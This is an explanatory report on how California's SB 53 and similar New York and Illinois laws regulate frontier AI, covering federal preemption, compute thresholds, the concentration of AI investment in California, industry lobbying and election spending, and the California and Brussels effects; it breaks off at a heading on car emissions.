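# California's influence on AI safety regulation and the alignment of state AI laws

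## Who makes AI law in the United States?

Most of the leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have their headquarters in California. In September 2025, the state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US law aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares them with California's. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. How much California influences AI law elsewhere, and whether the states can keep their rules aligned, depends first on who has the power to make AI law.

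### State power and its limits

A US state needs no special permission to regulate because its legislature holds the police power. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) defines this as a state's inherent and general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. It also covers consumer protection. The Tenth Amendment reserves this power to the states. The federal government has no such general power, so Congress must base each statute on a power the Constitution grants it, such as the power to tax and spend or to regulate commerce between the states. Courts have interpreted those powers so broadly that in practice Congress can regulate most of the economy.

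Federal and state regulation therefore commonly overlap. LSU Law Center's *The Police Power* gives food and drug rules, environmental law and workplace safety as examples of federal regulation; states have companion laws in most of these fields, and local officials inspect restaurants.

A state can't regulate in ways that conflict with the Constitution or a valid federal law. The Constitution bars states from violating the Bill of Rights or burdening interstate commerce in ways that the Commerce Clause forbids. Little federal law deals with AI. Existing statutes on fraud or discrimination still apply when someone uses AI to break them, but as of December 2026 Congress has passed no general AI statute. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned consumers' electricity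 costs.

States have stepped in to regulate AI. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were regulating more. They were addressing chatbots that talk with children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Levy also found that legislators were retreating from the broadest earlier bills, several of which governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped as too hard on the industry.

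### From bill to enforceable law

States differ slightly in how a bill becomes law, and California's process is a fair example. Most bills there need 21 votes in the 40-member Senate and 41 in the 80-member Assembly, but bills that spend money or take effect immediately need two-thirds of each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or do nothing. If the governor does nothing, the bill becomes law after 12 or 30 days, depending on the time of year, according to the California Department of General Services' *BILLS (AB/SB)*. A president, by contrast, can sometimes block a federal bill by not acting on it.

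California's legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in both houses, but overrides are extremely rare, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. A governor therefore has bargaining power long before a bill arrives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) recounts how the controversy pushed later bills in several states away from liability and towards disclosure. New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill in June 2025, and the governor had until the end of December to negotiate changes.

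Statutes often leave details for an executive agency to fill in by regulation after the bill is signed. SB 53, for instance, lets California's Office of Emergency Services decide which federal incident-reporting rules a company may follow in place of the state's own. Some statutes let injured people sue, while others leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. How strictly such a law is enforced depends a good deal on the staff and priorities of that office.

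### Floors, ceilings and patchworks

When a federal law and a state law conflict, the federal one wins. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and the resulting displacement of state law is called preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide preemption into two types in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress. In express preemption, the text of a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In implied preemption, a court infers the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose, even if the text does not mention it. A court may do so because federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers,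 but so inconsistently that neither side can count on it.

EPIC, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The orthodox view is that a president acting alone, including by executive order, cannot do so. Whether an agency can depends on what power Congress has given it, because a valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can.

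How much state law a federal statute displaces depends on how Congress writes it. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go beyond it. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example. The Act displaces state pollution standards that are weaker than the federal one, but a regulation under it provides that states "may develop water quality standards more stringent than required". A federal ceiling stops states from going further, and in its strongest form it bars them from regulating the subject at all. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so California may not cap the air fare from Los Angeles to New York.

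A ceiling can also be temporary, since a law can include a "sunset" provision that automatically repeals a section or the whole law (Duke University, 2022). Congress can also bar state rules without writing federal rules to replace them. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have done this, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025. States can preempt their own cities and counties too. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

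Much of the argument over AI law is about whether federal rules should be a floor that states can build on or a ceiling they cannot exceed. Supporters of broad preemption, as Adkins and colleagues summarise them, cite the benefits of uniform national rules and of concentrating expertise in federal agencies. Opponents value state experimentation and voters' greater control over state legislatures. They add that state courts compensate people whom federal rules fail to protect. A floor does not satisfy supporters of preemption because each state can still add different requirements, while a ceiling set at a weak federal standard offers opponents very little because no state could make up the shortfall.

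Where no ceiling exists, states may differ, and critics call the result a patchwork, meaning a set of state laws on one subject that differ in scope, definitions or duties. Harmonisation is any process that makes such laws the same, compatible or mutually accepted, so it does not require identical wording. For example, California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents. New York gives 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The two laws therefore do not contradict each other, though the company must file twice and report sooner than California requires.

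State laws that use the same words to mean different things can cause more trouble. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that two states could adopt what looks like the same technical threshold but measure it differently, so that a model falls under the law in one state but not the other.

### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those that run ChatGPT or Claude. No court could apply "most capable" as a test, so legislators set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. It counts as a frontier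 model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. This takes a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, each one an addition or a multiplication. The legal threshold of 10^26, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, is a total number of operations, not a rate. The abbreviation "FLOPS" can cause confusion because in computing it often means floating-point operations *per second*, and both CSIS and Ball and Ramakrishnan mistakenly define the threshold that way. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2022, would need roughly 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while a hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need less than twelve days.

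Legislators chose computation for practical reasons. Models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The threshold also excludes almost all developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. The threshold goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the European Union's AI Act uses one ten times lower, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* points out.

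Ball and Ramakrishnan note, however, that no research finding ties the 10^26 threshold to catastrophic potential. SB 1047's supporters mostly defended it as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. That proxy soon looked less reliable. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that improved by reasoning for longer before it answered. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Quite ordinary models may also eventually cross the threshold, because computation gets cheaper every year.

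SB 53 addresses part of this criticism. It counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, and it places its heaviest duties only on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definitions. But the text leaves unclear whether a developer must count the computation that produced synthetic training data, or count computation twice when a failed run restarts. Ball and Ramakrishnan list both questions as likely disputes. They would prefer the law to apply based on a company's size, measured, for example, by its yearly spending on AI research.

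### Rules on development and rules on use

Laws on frontier models are a small part of state AI law. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, according to CSIS, and only a handful concern frontier models. Most of the others address the use of AI in particular settings.

A development rule, such as SB 53, governs how a company builds, tests, secures and releases the most advanced models, whatever its customers later do with them. A use rule governs how AI is used, such as when an employer ranks job applicants, an insurer decides whether to pay for treatment, a companion chatbot talks with a fourteen-year-old, or a campaign runs an advertisement with a synthetic voice. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour company size as the trigger for regulation. Rules with that trigger would still be development rules in this sense, because they would govern how frontier developers work.

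Rules on AI development bind a few very large companies, while rules on AI use may bind every employer or hospital in the state. The two kinds of rule also differ in geography, which will matter when courts ask how far one state's power extends. Colorado's hiring rule mostly concerns jobs in Colorado, but a New York rule on frontier AI development governs work done largely in and around San Francisco.

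Those who favour rules on how AI is used argue that developers need freedom to experiment and that the law should apply only where AI affects people's lives. Supporters of rules on the models themselves say these put the compliance burden on developers and leave everyone else free to use the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use rules are less burdensome, because a business that faces paperwork every time it uses AI may use less of it, which hurts developers as well.

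The boundary between regulating AI development and regulating AI use is not perfectly clean. The company that trains a model often also runs the chatbot built on it, so a rule about how that chatbot must respond to a suicidal teenager governs use but may well force changes in training. The boundary could still affect which state laws remain in force. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft in Congress that would displace state laws "related to AI development" for three years. On its face, that wording would cover SB 53 but not a law on AI in hiring. Whether it would cover chatbot laws is more open to dispute.

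Hundreds of state AI bills may amount to a patchwork of rules on AI use, but their number is weak evidence that frontier laws diverge. CSIS finds that the frontier bills agree on the main obligations but differ in definitions and scope.

This division of power raises three questions. Why does California, one state among fifty, have so much influence on how companies build frontier AI? What would fifty separate regimes mean for those companies and for the people the laws are supposed to protect? If Congress does not settle the matter, how can the states align their rules?

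## How much of the AI industry and its money is in California, and who gains leverage from that?

The San Francisco Bay Area received about 77% of the venture capital that went to American startups in the first half of 2026. Venture capital is money investors put into young private companies in return for shares, and it has paid for much of the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI developers. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly count by a data company and the investors' trade association, puts the national total for those six months at $412.7 billion, 86% of which went to AI companies. GeekWire (2026) reported from the same data that the Bay Area received $319 billion. Los Angeles and San Diego add a few percentage points, so California's share was probably around four-fifths.

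Some published figures are higher. In August, GovTech's *Billionaire Tax Threat Hasn't Stifled Venture Capital Investment* (2026), a reprint from the Los Angeles Times, put California's total for the year so far at $366 billion, or around 90% of the country's. But the same article says the state attracted three times as much as all other states combined, which would be 75%, so the two shares can't both be right. The higher one may come from dividing California's August total by the national total at the end of June, which gives 89%.

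US funding then fell 40% from the second quarter to the third (Bishop 2026, *Rocket fuel*). The national total through September was still $515.8 billion, and AI's share was 82.7% (Dominguez 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*).

For a share of the world, KPMG (2026) counted $560.4 billion of venture investment in all industries and countries in the first half of the year, which would give the Bay Area about 57%. The best figures for AI alone are a year older. TechBriefly (2026), reporting data from Crunchbase, a rival of PitchBook, gives the Bay Area about 60% of the world's AI funding in 2025, or $126 billion out of $211 billion. California as a whole took 80% of American AI funding that year, according to a Crunchbase article that appears on another site as CryptoRank's *What's Fueling California's Record Run For Startup Funding?*

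It's unwise to combine figures from these sources because they define an AI company differently. The National Venture Capital Association's yearbook (NVCA 2026) counts $222 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2025, which is more than Crunchbase counts for the whole world.

### How a few funding rounds change the picture

California's share of the money has grown a good deal faster than its share of the companies. Axios (2026) traced both back a decade in the PitchBook-NVCA data:

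| Year | California's share of US venture dollars | California's share of US venture deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 47.2% | 32.5% |
| 2023 | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| 2024 | 54.2% | 31.7% |
| 2025 | 62% | 31.5% |

The gap comes from a handful of very large funding rounds. In 2025, by NVCA's slightly later count, California companies raised $191.2 billion out of $320 billion, or 60%. Five companies (OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks) raised nearly $60 billion. Subtracting that from both figures leaves California with about $131 billion out of $260 billion, or 50%. The true share is a little higher, because CoreWeave is a New Jersey company and its money should not be subtracted from California's total.

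The effect was much larger in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion in the first half of the year, 43% of all startup funding in the world, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE (2026). Without those two companies, the Bay Area's total falls from $319 billion to $102 billion and the national total falls to about $196 billion, so the region's share drops from 77% to 52%. This estimate is rough because it combines two providers' data and removes giant rounds from only one region. It still suggests that the two companies account for most of the recent rise in California's dominance, and that without them the state would have about half of American venture money, as it did in 2015.

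The same few deals distort the trend over time. US startups raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarterly record, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). But without five of those deals, investment would have fallen from the quarter before, according to Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026).

The announced size of a funding round can also exceed the new cash a company has received. OpenAI had received only a small part of its $122 billion round by the end of that quarter, Axios reported, and it may never receive all of it. Anthropic's $65 billion spring round included $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. NVCA also estimates that about 30% of AI investment in 2025 was circular, meaning that large cloud-computing companies invested in AI developers that are also their customers,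 so much of the money may return to them as payment for computing.

All of these counts assign investment to the company's location. PitchBook-NVCA uses the metropolitan area of the company's headquarters, regardless of who invested or where the company spends the money. When Amazon, in Seattle, invests in OpenAI, in San Francisco, the whole sum counts as Californian, even if OpenAI spends it on a data centre in Texas. Many of the investors are Californian too. Over the past decade, half of all commitments to US venture funds went to the Bay Area, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025). But the largest AI rounds also include money from corporations and foreign governments' wealth funds.

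The venture figures are good evidence of which companies California has leverage over, but they don't reliably show how much AI money the state's economy receives. They also leave out Google and Meta, which are public companies that fund AI research from their own revenue.

### Headquarters, jobs and output

Headquarters are a steadier measure than funding. Twelve of the fifteen leading private startups that PitchBook-NVCA lists are in California. The top two, Anthropic and OpenAI, are both in San Francisco. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest round and OpenAI at $852 billion. Google and Meta are headquartered about half an hour south.

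An older count, in Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024), found 32 of Forbes' top 50 AI companies in the state. Brookings also wrongly lists Microsoft among the frontier developers based in California. Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington State, as does Amazon. Brookings was right to include xAI at the time, but Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which has its headquarters in Texas, bought it in early 2026. Most of the leading developers are in California, but Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, which are among the richest companies in the world, are based elsewhere.

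The data on jobs are thinner. AI World, using figures from Stanford's AI Index, reports that employers in California posted as many AI jobs in 2025 as employers in Germany, France and Italy combined. The count covers any posting that asks for AI skills, so it may include a hospital's data analysts as well as a frontier developer's researchers. California ranks third by AI jobs' share of all postings, at 2.67%, behind Washington State at 3.80% and Massachusetts at 2.91%, according to Productive's *America's AI Hiring Boom* (2026), a software vendor's study and not a strong source. AI work in this broad sense is spread across the country far more evenly than AI capital is. But PitchBook-NVCA describes the people who can build frontier models as scarce and concentrated on the West Coast, particularly in the Bay Area.

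California's economy reached $4.25 trillion in 2025, according to GovTech, larger than that of any country except the United States, China and Germany. Brookings put the state's share of US output at 14.5% in 2024. California therefore matters much more as the home of AI developers than as a market for their products. It has perhaps four-fifths of the startup funding, but its share of the market is closer to a seventh.

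### What California can do to the companies

A company's headquarters gives its home state powers that other states lack. The home state's courts can hear almost any claim against the company, while courts elsewhere can usually hear only claims connected to what the company did there. California's attorney general can demand documents from an office in San Francisco, or question the engineers who work there, without asking another state's courts for help. If the company loses a case and refuses to pay, California can seize property the company has in the state.

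How much leverage this gives California depends on the statute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is about one-millionth of Anthropic's valuation. A California court can make a frontier developer pay it, but the penalty alone is unlikely to change the developer's behavior.

California also has enough AI experts in its own universities to fill a policy working group, which few states could do. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he appointed such a group, and its report informed SB 53. One of its leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* points out that Li runs an AI startup worth $1 billion, and that its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that had lobbied against SB 1047. Her case shows how hard it is to find experts with no stake in the industry where it is so concentrated, though it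 isn't evidence that her advice was biased.

California also draws power from its market. Brookings observed that a company can more easily escape a rule that covers only firms based in the state than one that covers every firm doing business there, as California's consumer privacy law does. Moving its head office to Austin would not free a company from the broader kind of rule as long as it still served Californians.

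Brookings thought some companies might limit their business in California, and cited Anthropic's limited business in the European Union as a precedent. But Anthropic had opened its Claude chatbot to European users in May 2024, a few weeks before the Brookings article came out, so it seems to have delayed entering the market rather than refused to. The EU's rules are also stricter than California's. No leading developer has withdrawn its products from California over SB 53.

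### What the companies can do to California

A company can gain leverage by threatening to leave California, even if moving doesn't free it from the state's rules, because the state would still lose jobs and, above all, tax revenue.

California taxes gains on shares as ordinary income, at rates of up to 13.3%, so its budget rises and falls with the gains of people who own technology stock. The state's Department of Finance had forecast a $12.6 billion deficit for the fiscal year, but by August 2026 the forecast was a $4.5 billion surplus, a change GovTech attributes to the AI boom. Tax revenue may rise further, because OpenAI and Anthropic had by then both filed confidentially to list their shares, which would let founders, employees and early investors sell. The state collects about $1.3 billion for every $10 billion of Californians' realised gains taxed at the top rate.

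Most of this revenue comes from individuals and depends on where they live when they sell. A founder who moves to Nevada before selling can therefore cost the state a great deal even if the company stays in California. This explains why the most prominent relocation threats of 2026 were about tax. Supporters put a billionaire tax on California's November ballot to pay for healthcare and education. Google's co-founder Larry Page gave $100 million to fight it, and Newsom also opposed it, arguing that it would drive investors away. Some very rich residents did leave. Since Newsom accepts the relocation argument about tax, AI companies have reason to expect him to listen when they make a similar argument about regulation.

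Companies' actual moves give that argument little support so far. Oracle moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2020 and Tesla followed in 2021, before anyone had proposed a frontier AI law. When Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move too, he cited a California law on what schools tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. He publicly supported SB 1047 that same summer.

Investors also stayed in California after SB 53 became law in September 2025. In January 2026 Axios looked for signs of the exodus that some investors had predicted and didn't find them. California's share of deals, which the giant rounds barely affect, was almost the same in 2025 as in 2024. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because companies take years to move, SB 53 asks fairly little of them, and nobody knows what they would do under a law that imposed large liabilities. It still suggests that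 a frontier developer would give up a lot by leaving, since the researchers it needs mostly live nearby and its competitors would be glad to hire them.

### Lobbying the governor

A governor who worries about losing the AI economy can be a better target for lobbyists than a legislature. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained this approach in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026). He called governors "incredibly important" and said that Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would hurt their states' share of the AI economy. Because both governors already had this concern, OpenAI didn't have to threaten to leave for the approach to work.

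Politico reported that California and New York passed their frontier laws after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists, and that the laws largely reflect what the company wanted. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that worked on SB 53, said OpenAI worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047, and succeeded in weakening New York's law by pressing Hochul to match it to California's. The New Republic reported that OpenAI also subpoenaed Calvin, demanding "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

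Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom, rejected this account. She told Politico that the governor's AI decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and that "there is no one with an outsized seat at this table". She said any suggestion otherwise insulted the many people who helped write the laws.

All three have an interest in what they say. A lobbyist wants to look influential, an advocate wants to explain why a law came out weaker than hoped, and a governor's office wants to look independent. But Lehane and Calvin are opponents, so their agreement that OpenAI changed the laws, largely through the governors, is better evidence than either statement alone. Their shared account is compatible with part of the office's reply, since a company can have real influence on a law without being the only one to have it.

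### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates' campaigns.

The largest super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Andreessen Horowitz. By late June it had raised over $100 million and taken part in nearly 30 races, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). That is a huge sum in politics, but Anthropic's spring funding round was 650 times as large.

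Politico reported that by May, super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten California Assembly and Senate races. That is about $1 million a race for seats in the legislature that writes the laws these companies care about most. The figure predates the June primary, so it doesn't show what the companies gained from the spending.

The most closely watched contest was in New York, where Alex Bores ran for Congress in a Manhattan district whose Democratic primary on June 23 would in effect choose the winner. Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future made him its top target. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* reports that the committee spent $8.15 million against him, while super PACs with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million supporting him. He lost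 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, 39.1% to 35.0%.

The idea that the industry bought this result doesn't fit the details very well. The side that favoured AI regulation outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Lasher also had $10 million of help from a super PAC with backing from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. He had the retiring congressman's support too. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's add up to about $18 million, close to what the Anthropic-linked groups spent for Bores. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so Bores lost to another supporter of AI regulation. Axios concluded that the result was not a simple victory for AI money.

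Elsewhere, neither side got much for its money. Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had gained very little from their spending across 35 elections. It reported that AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections by late June, with $22 million from groups that favour light regulation and nearly $28 million from groups that favour safety rules. About two-thirds of the pro-safety money went into the Bores race. These totals appear to rest on federal filings, which would leave out the Meta and Google money in California's state races. Including it would put the light-regulation side at roughly $33 million and the pro-safety side at roughly $28 million.

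Anthropic's involvement makes it harder to say what "the industry" wants. Most of the large sums on both sides came from people or groups with ties to AI developers in San Francisco.

### Has the money weakened the rules?

The industry has not been able to prevent regulation. The New Republic reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and he did. A year later he signed SB 53, and New York and Illinois then passed their own laws.

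The companies did much better on what the laws contain. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a means of shutting a model down, and SB 53 requires neither. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators also weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. It's hard to say how much of this the lobbying caused. Even without it, Newsom might have doubted SB 1047, and any sensible legislator would have written a milder bill after a veto. SB 53 demands less than SB 1047 would have, but a good deal more than the voluntary commitments that preceded it.

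The evidence is broadly consistent with the industry's wealth influencing AI regulation. That influence seems to come mainly from governors wanting to keep the AI economy and its tax revenue, and much less from election spending, which has been far more visible but has achieved little. Election spending could matter more if the companies put a larger share of their money into it.

Illinois is a partial exception. OpenAI endorsed its bill even though it included the mandatory third-party audits that California had dropped. Calvin, who had expected the company to push for a copy of the California and New York laws without the audits, told Politico that the endorsement was a pleasant surprise. OpenAI may have decided that opposing every strong rule was damaging public trust in the company, or that audits were acceptable in exchange for similar laws in several large states.

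The main effect of the spending could also be invisible in election results. During the campaign, Bores warned that the attack would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). If so, some bills would never be introduced. Illinois legislators still advanced their bill in May, when Leading the Future had already spent well over $1 million against Bores. But they had OpenAI's endorsement by then, so their example is little evidence of what a legislator would risk by defying the whole industry.

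## When does one state's rule become the rule everywhere?

A California law can change what companies do in Ohio without any action by Ohio's legislature. David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this the California effect in his book *Trading Up* (1995). He argued that strict rules in a large, rich market can spread to the places that trade with it. Critics of globalisation expected the opposite, a "race to the bottom" in which governments compete for business by relaxing their rules. Their model was Delaware, which beat other American states in attracting company registrations by offering the corporate law that managers liked best.

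*Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) explains how the California effect works. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a strict market has to meet its standard. Once the manufacturer has paid to redesign its product, it may find it cheaper to make one version for every market than to make two. It then has a reason to ask its own government for the same standard, because competitors that sell only at home would have to bear the cost too. Environmental groups want the stricter standard for their own reasons, so they may lobby alongside the manufacturer.

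A state's rules on products spread much more easily than its rules on how companies make them. Vogel and Kagan cite the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who pointed out that steel from a dirty furnace is indistinguishable from steel from a clean one. A country can refuse to import a car that pollutes, but its rules on furnaces give a foreign steelmaker no reason to change.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and in a shorter article, *Exporting Standards* (2014). Earlier scholars had relied mainly on market size and economies of scale. Bradford argued that these could not explain why the EU exports so many rules while other large economies export few, and set out five conditions:

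1. The jurisdiction has a large market, so companies lose more by leaving than by complying.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
3. It prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell in laxer places too, but not the reverse.
4. It regulates something that can't easily move. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
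5. Companies can't split their products or conduct by jurisdiction, or would find it too expensive. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Conduct can be non-divisible for legal, technical or economic reasons. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval of the deal became irrelevant, because two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Bradford wrote that Google adjusted its practices worldwide because it was technically difficult to isolate its European data. Dow Chemical could have made separate products for Europe but found it cheaper to make everything to the EU's standard. By contrast, film distributors split DVDs by region, and an employer can give its French staff long holidays without giving them to anyone else.

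If a market meets the first four conditions but companies can split their products, they will obey the strict rule there and nowhere else.

### Two routes

Bradford distinguishes two ways for a rule to spread. In the de facto route, companies apply one jurisdiction's rule everywhere while the law elsewhere stays the same. In the de jure route, other legislatures enact the rule themselves. The first can lead to the second when companies lobby for a rule they already follow. Legislators may also copy a law because it seems to work. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whom Vogel and Kagan discuss, calls this a demonstration effect, because once producers meet a strict standard in one place, producers elsewhere can't easily argue that meeting it is impossible or ruinously expensive.

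People outside California get firmer protection from a rule their own state enacts than from one a company extends to them by choice. A company that voluntarily applies a California rule in Ohio can stop the next month, and Ohio's attorney general has no Ohio statute to enforce. If Ohio enacts the rule, the company has to obey it until the legislature repeals it.

A hypothetical example shows when a company would choose the de facto route. Suppose a developer earns $7 billion a year from American customers, $1 billion of it in California. The state requires a chatbot safeguard that costs $30 million a year to build and maintain, however many people use it. The safeguard annoys some customers, so the developer also loses 1% of its earnings wherever the safeguard applies. Running a separate California version costs another $20 million a year for location checks, testing and support.

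| Hypothetical choice | Safeguard | Lost earnings | Second version | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave California | $0 | $1,000 million | $0 | $1,000 million |
| Apply the rule nationwide | $30 million | $70 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Keep a separate California version | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |

The developer stays in California but applies the safeguard only there. It would extend the safeguard nationwide only if offering a second version cost more than $60 million, which is 1% of the $6 billion it earns in the other states. More generally, a company applies the strict rule everywhere when offering separate versions costs more than the earnings it would lose by applying the rule elsewhere.

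If the safeguard didn't annoy customers at all, even a very small cost of maintaining separate versions for different states would be enough to make the developer follow the rule nationwide. The developer would also follow it nationwide if a separate version required training a second model for hundreds of millions of dollars.

A developer may also start applying a rule nationwide when more states copy it. Suppose the second version costs $40 million, so that splitting costs $80 million in total, compared with $100 million for applying the rule nationwide. Now suppose that states where the developer earns another $3 billion adopt the same rule. The safeguard then loses the developer $70 million in the states that require it, which raises the total cost of splitting to $110 million. Applying the rule nationwide still costs $100 million, so the developer switches, and customers in states that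 never passed the law also get the safeguard. A few large states can therefore set a national rule that none of them could have set alone, provided their rules are similar enough for one version to satisfy them all.

### How well frontier AI fits

California's market is large enough to make leaving it unattractive to AI developers. Bradford notes that an EU directive on scrapped cars hardly affected American manufacturers because they sold almost no cars in Europe. No large AI developer is in that position in California, which has about a seventh of the American economy. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish documents and report incidents, which costs very little compared with losing the state's customers.

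California's regulatory capacity is harder to judge. The state has plenty of expertise, but Bradford emphasizes the power to exclude companies that don't comply. SB 53 allows only civil penalties, which a large developer could treat as a fee, though it might still want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

California does not have the strictest rule on every point. New York has a shorter deadline for most incident reports, and Illinois requires independent audits. Bradford foresaw that when several jurisdictions are each strict about something different, companies that can't vary their conduct by jurisdiction may end up following a combination stricter than any one of them requires. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, similarly predicts that many frontier AI developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Dunne bases this prediction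 on an analogy to Europe's privacy law, not on evidence of what AI developers have done. If the prediction is right, Illinois's audit rule will be the one that spreads.

California's reach is more secure because its customers can't easily move. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it trains, regardless of where it is based, so the law can apply to out-of-state developers that serve Californians, although the Constitution may limit how far California can regulate work done in other states. The state could also regulate the development work that companies headquartered around San Francisco do there, even if they sold nothing to Californians.

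Vogel's theory can apply to SB 53 even though the law mostly governs how companies develop and test models, and Vogel accepted that rules on production don't usually spread through trade. AI differs from steel because a developer trains a model once, at great expense, and then serves copies of it everywhere. If the developer tests that model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the results apply equally to the copy someone uses in Ohio. Training an untested version for the other 49 states would cost far more than it saved.

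A law's other duties differ in whether they spread beyond the state. A safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, is public everywhere once the developer posts it online. But a company can send an incident report to California without sending it to anyone else. An employer can also limit whistleblower protections to places where the law requires them, as with the labour rules in Bradford's examples.

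Chatbot features are also fairly easy to split by state. A developer can use account details, billing addresses and internet addresses to require an age check in California and leave it off in Nevada. These signals are sometimes wrong, but companies already rely on them, as Anthropic did when it delayed Claude's launch in the EU. Bradford warned that new technology could make it possible to divide services that were once indivisible. The developer might still choose one national version to keep its brand uniform or to avoid explaining why a teenager in Reno gets less protection than one in Sacramento. But the California effect should be much weaker for chatbot features than for tests and frameworks.

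### Car emissions

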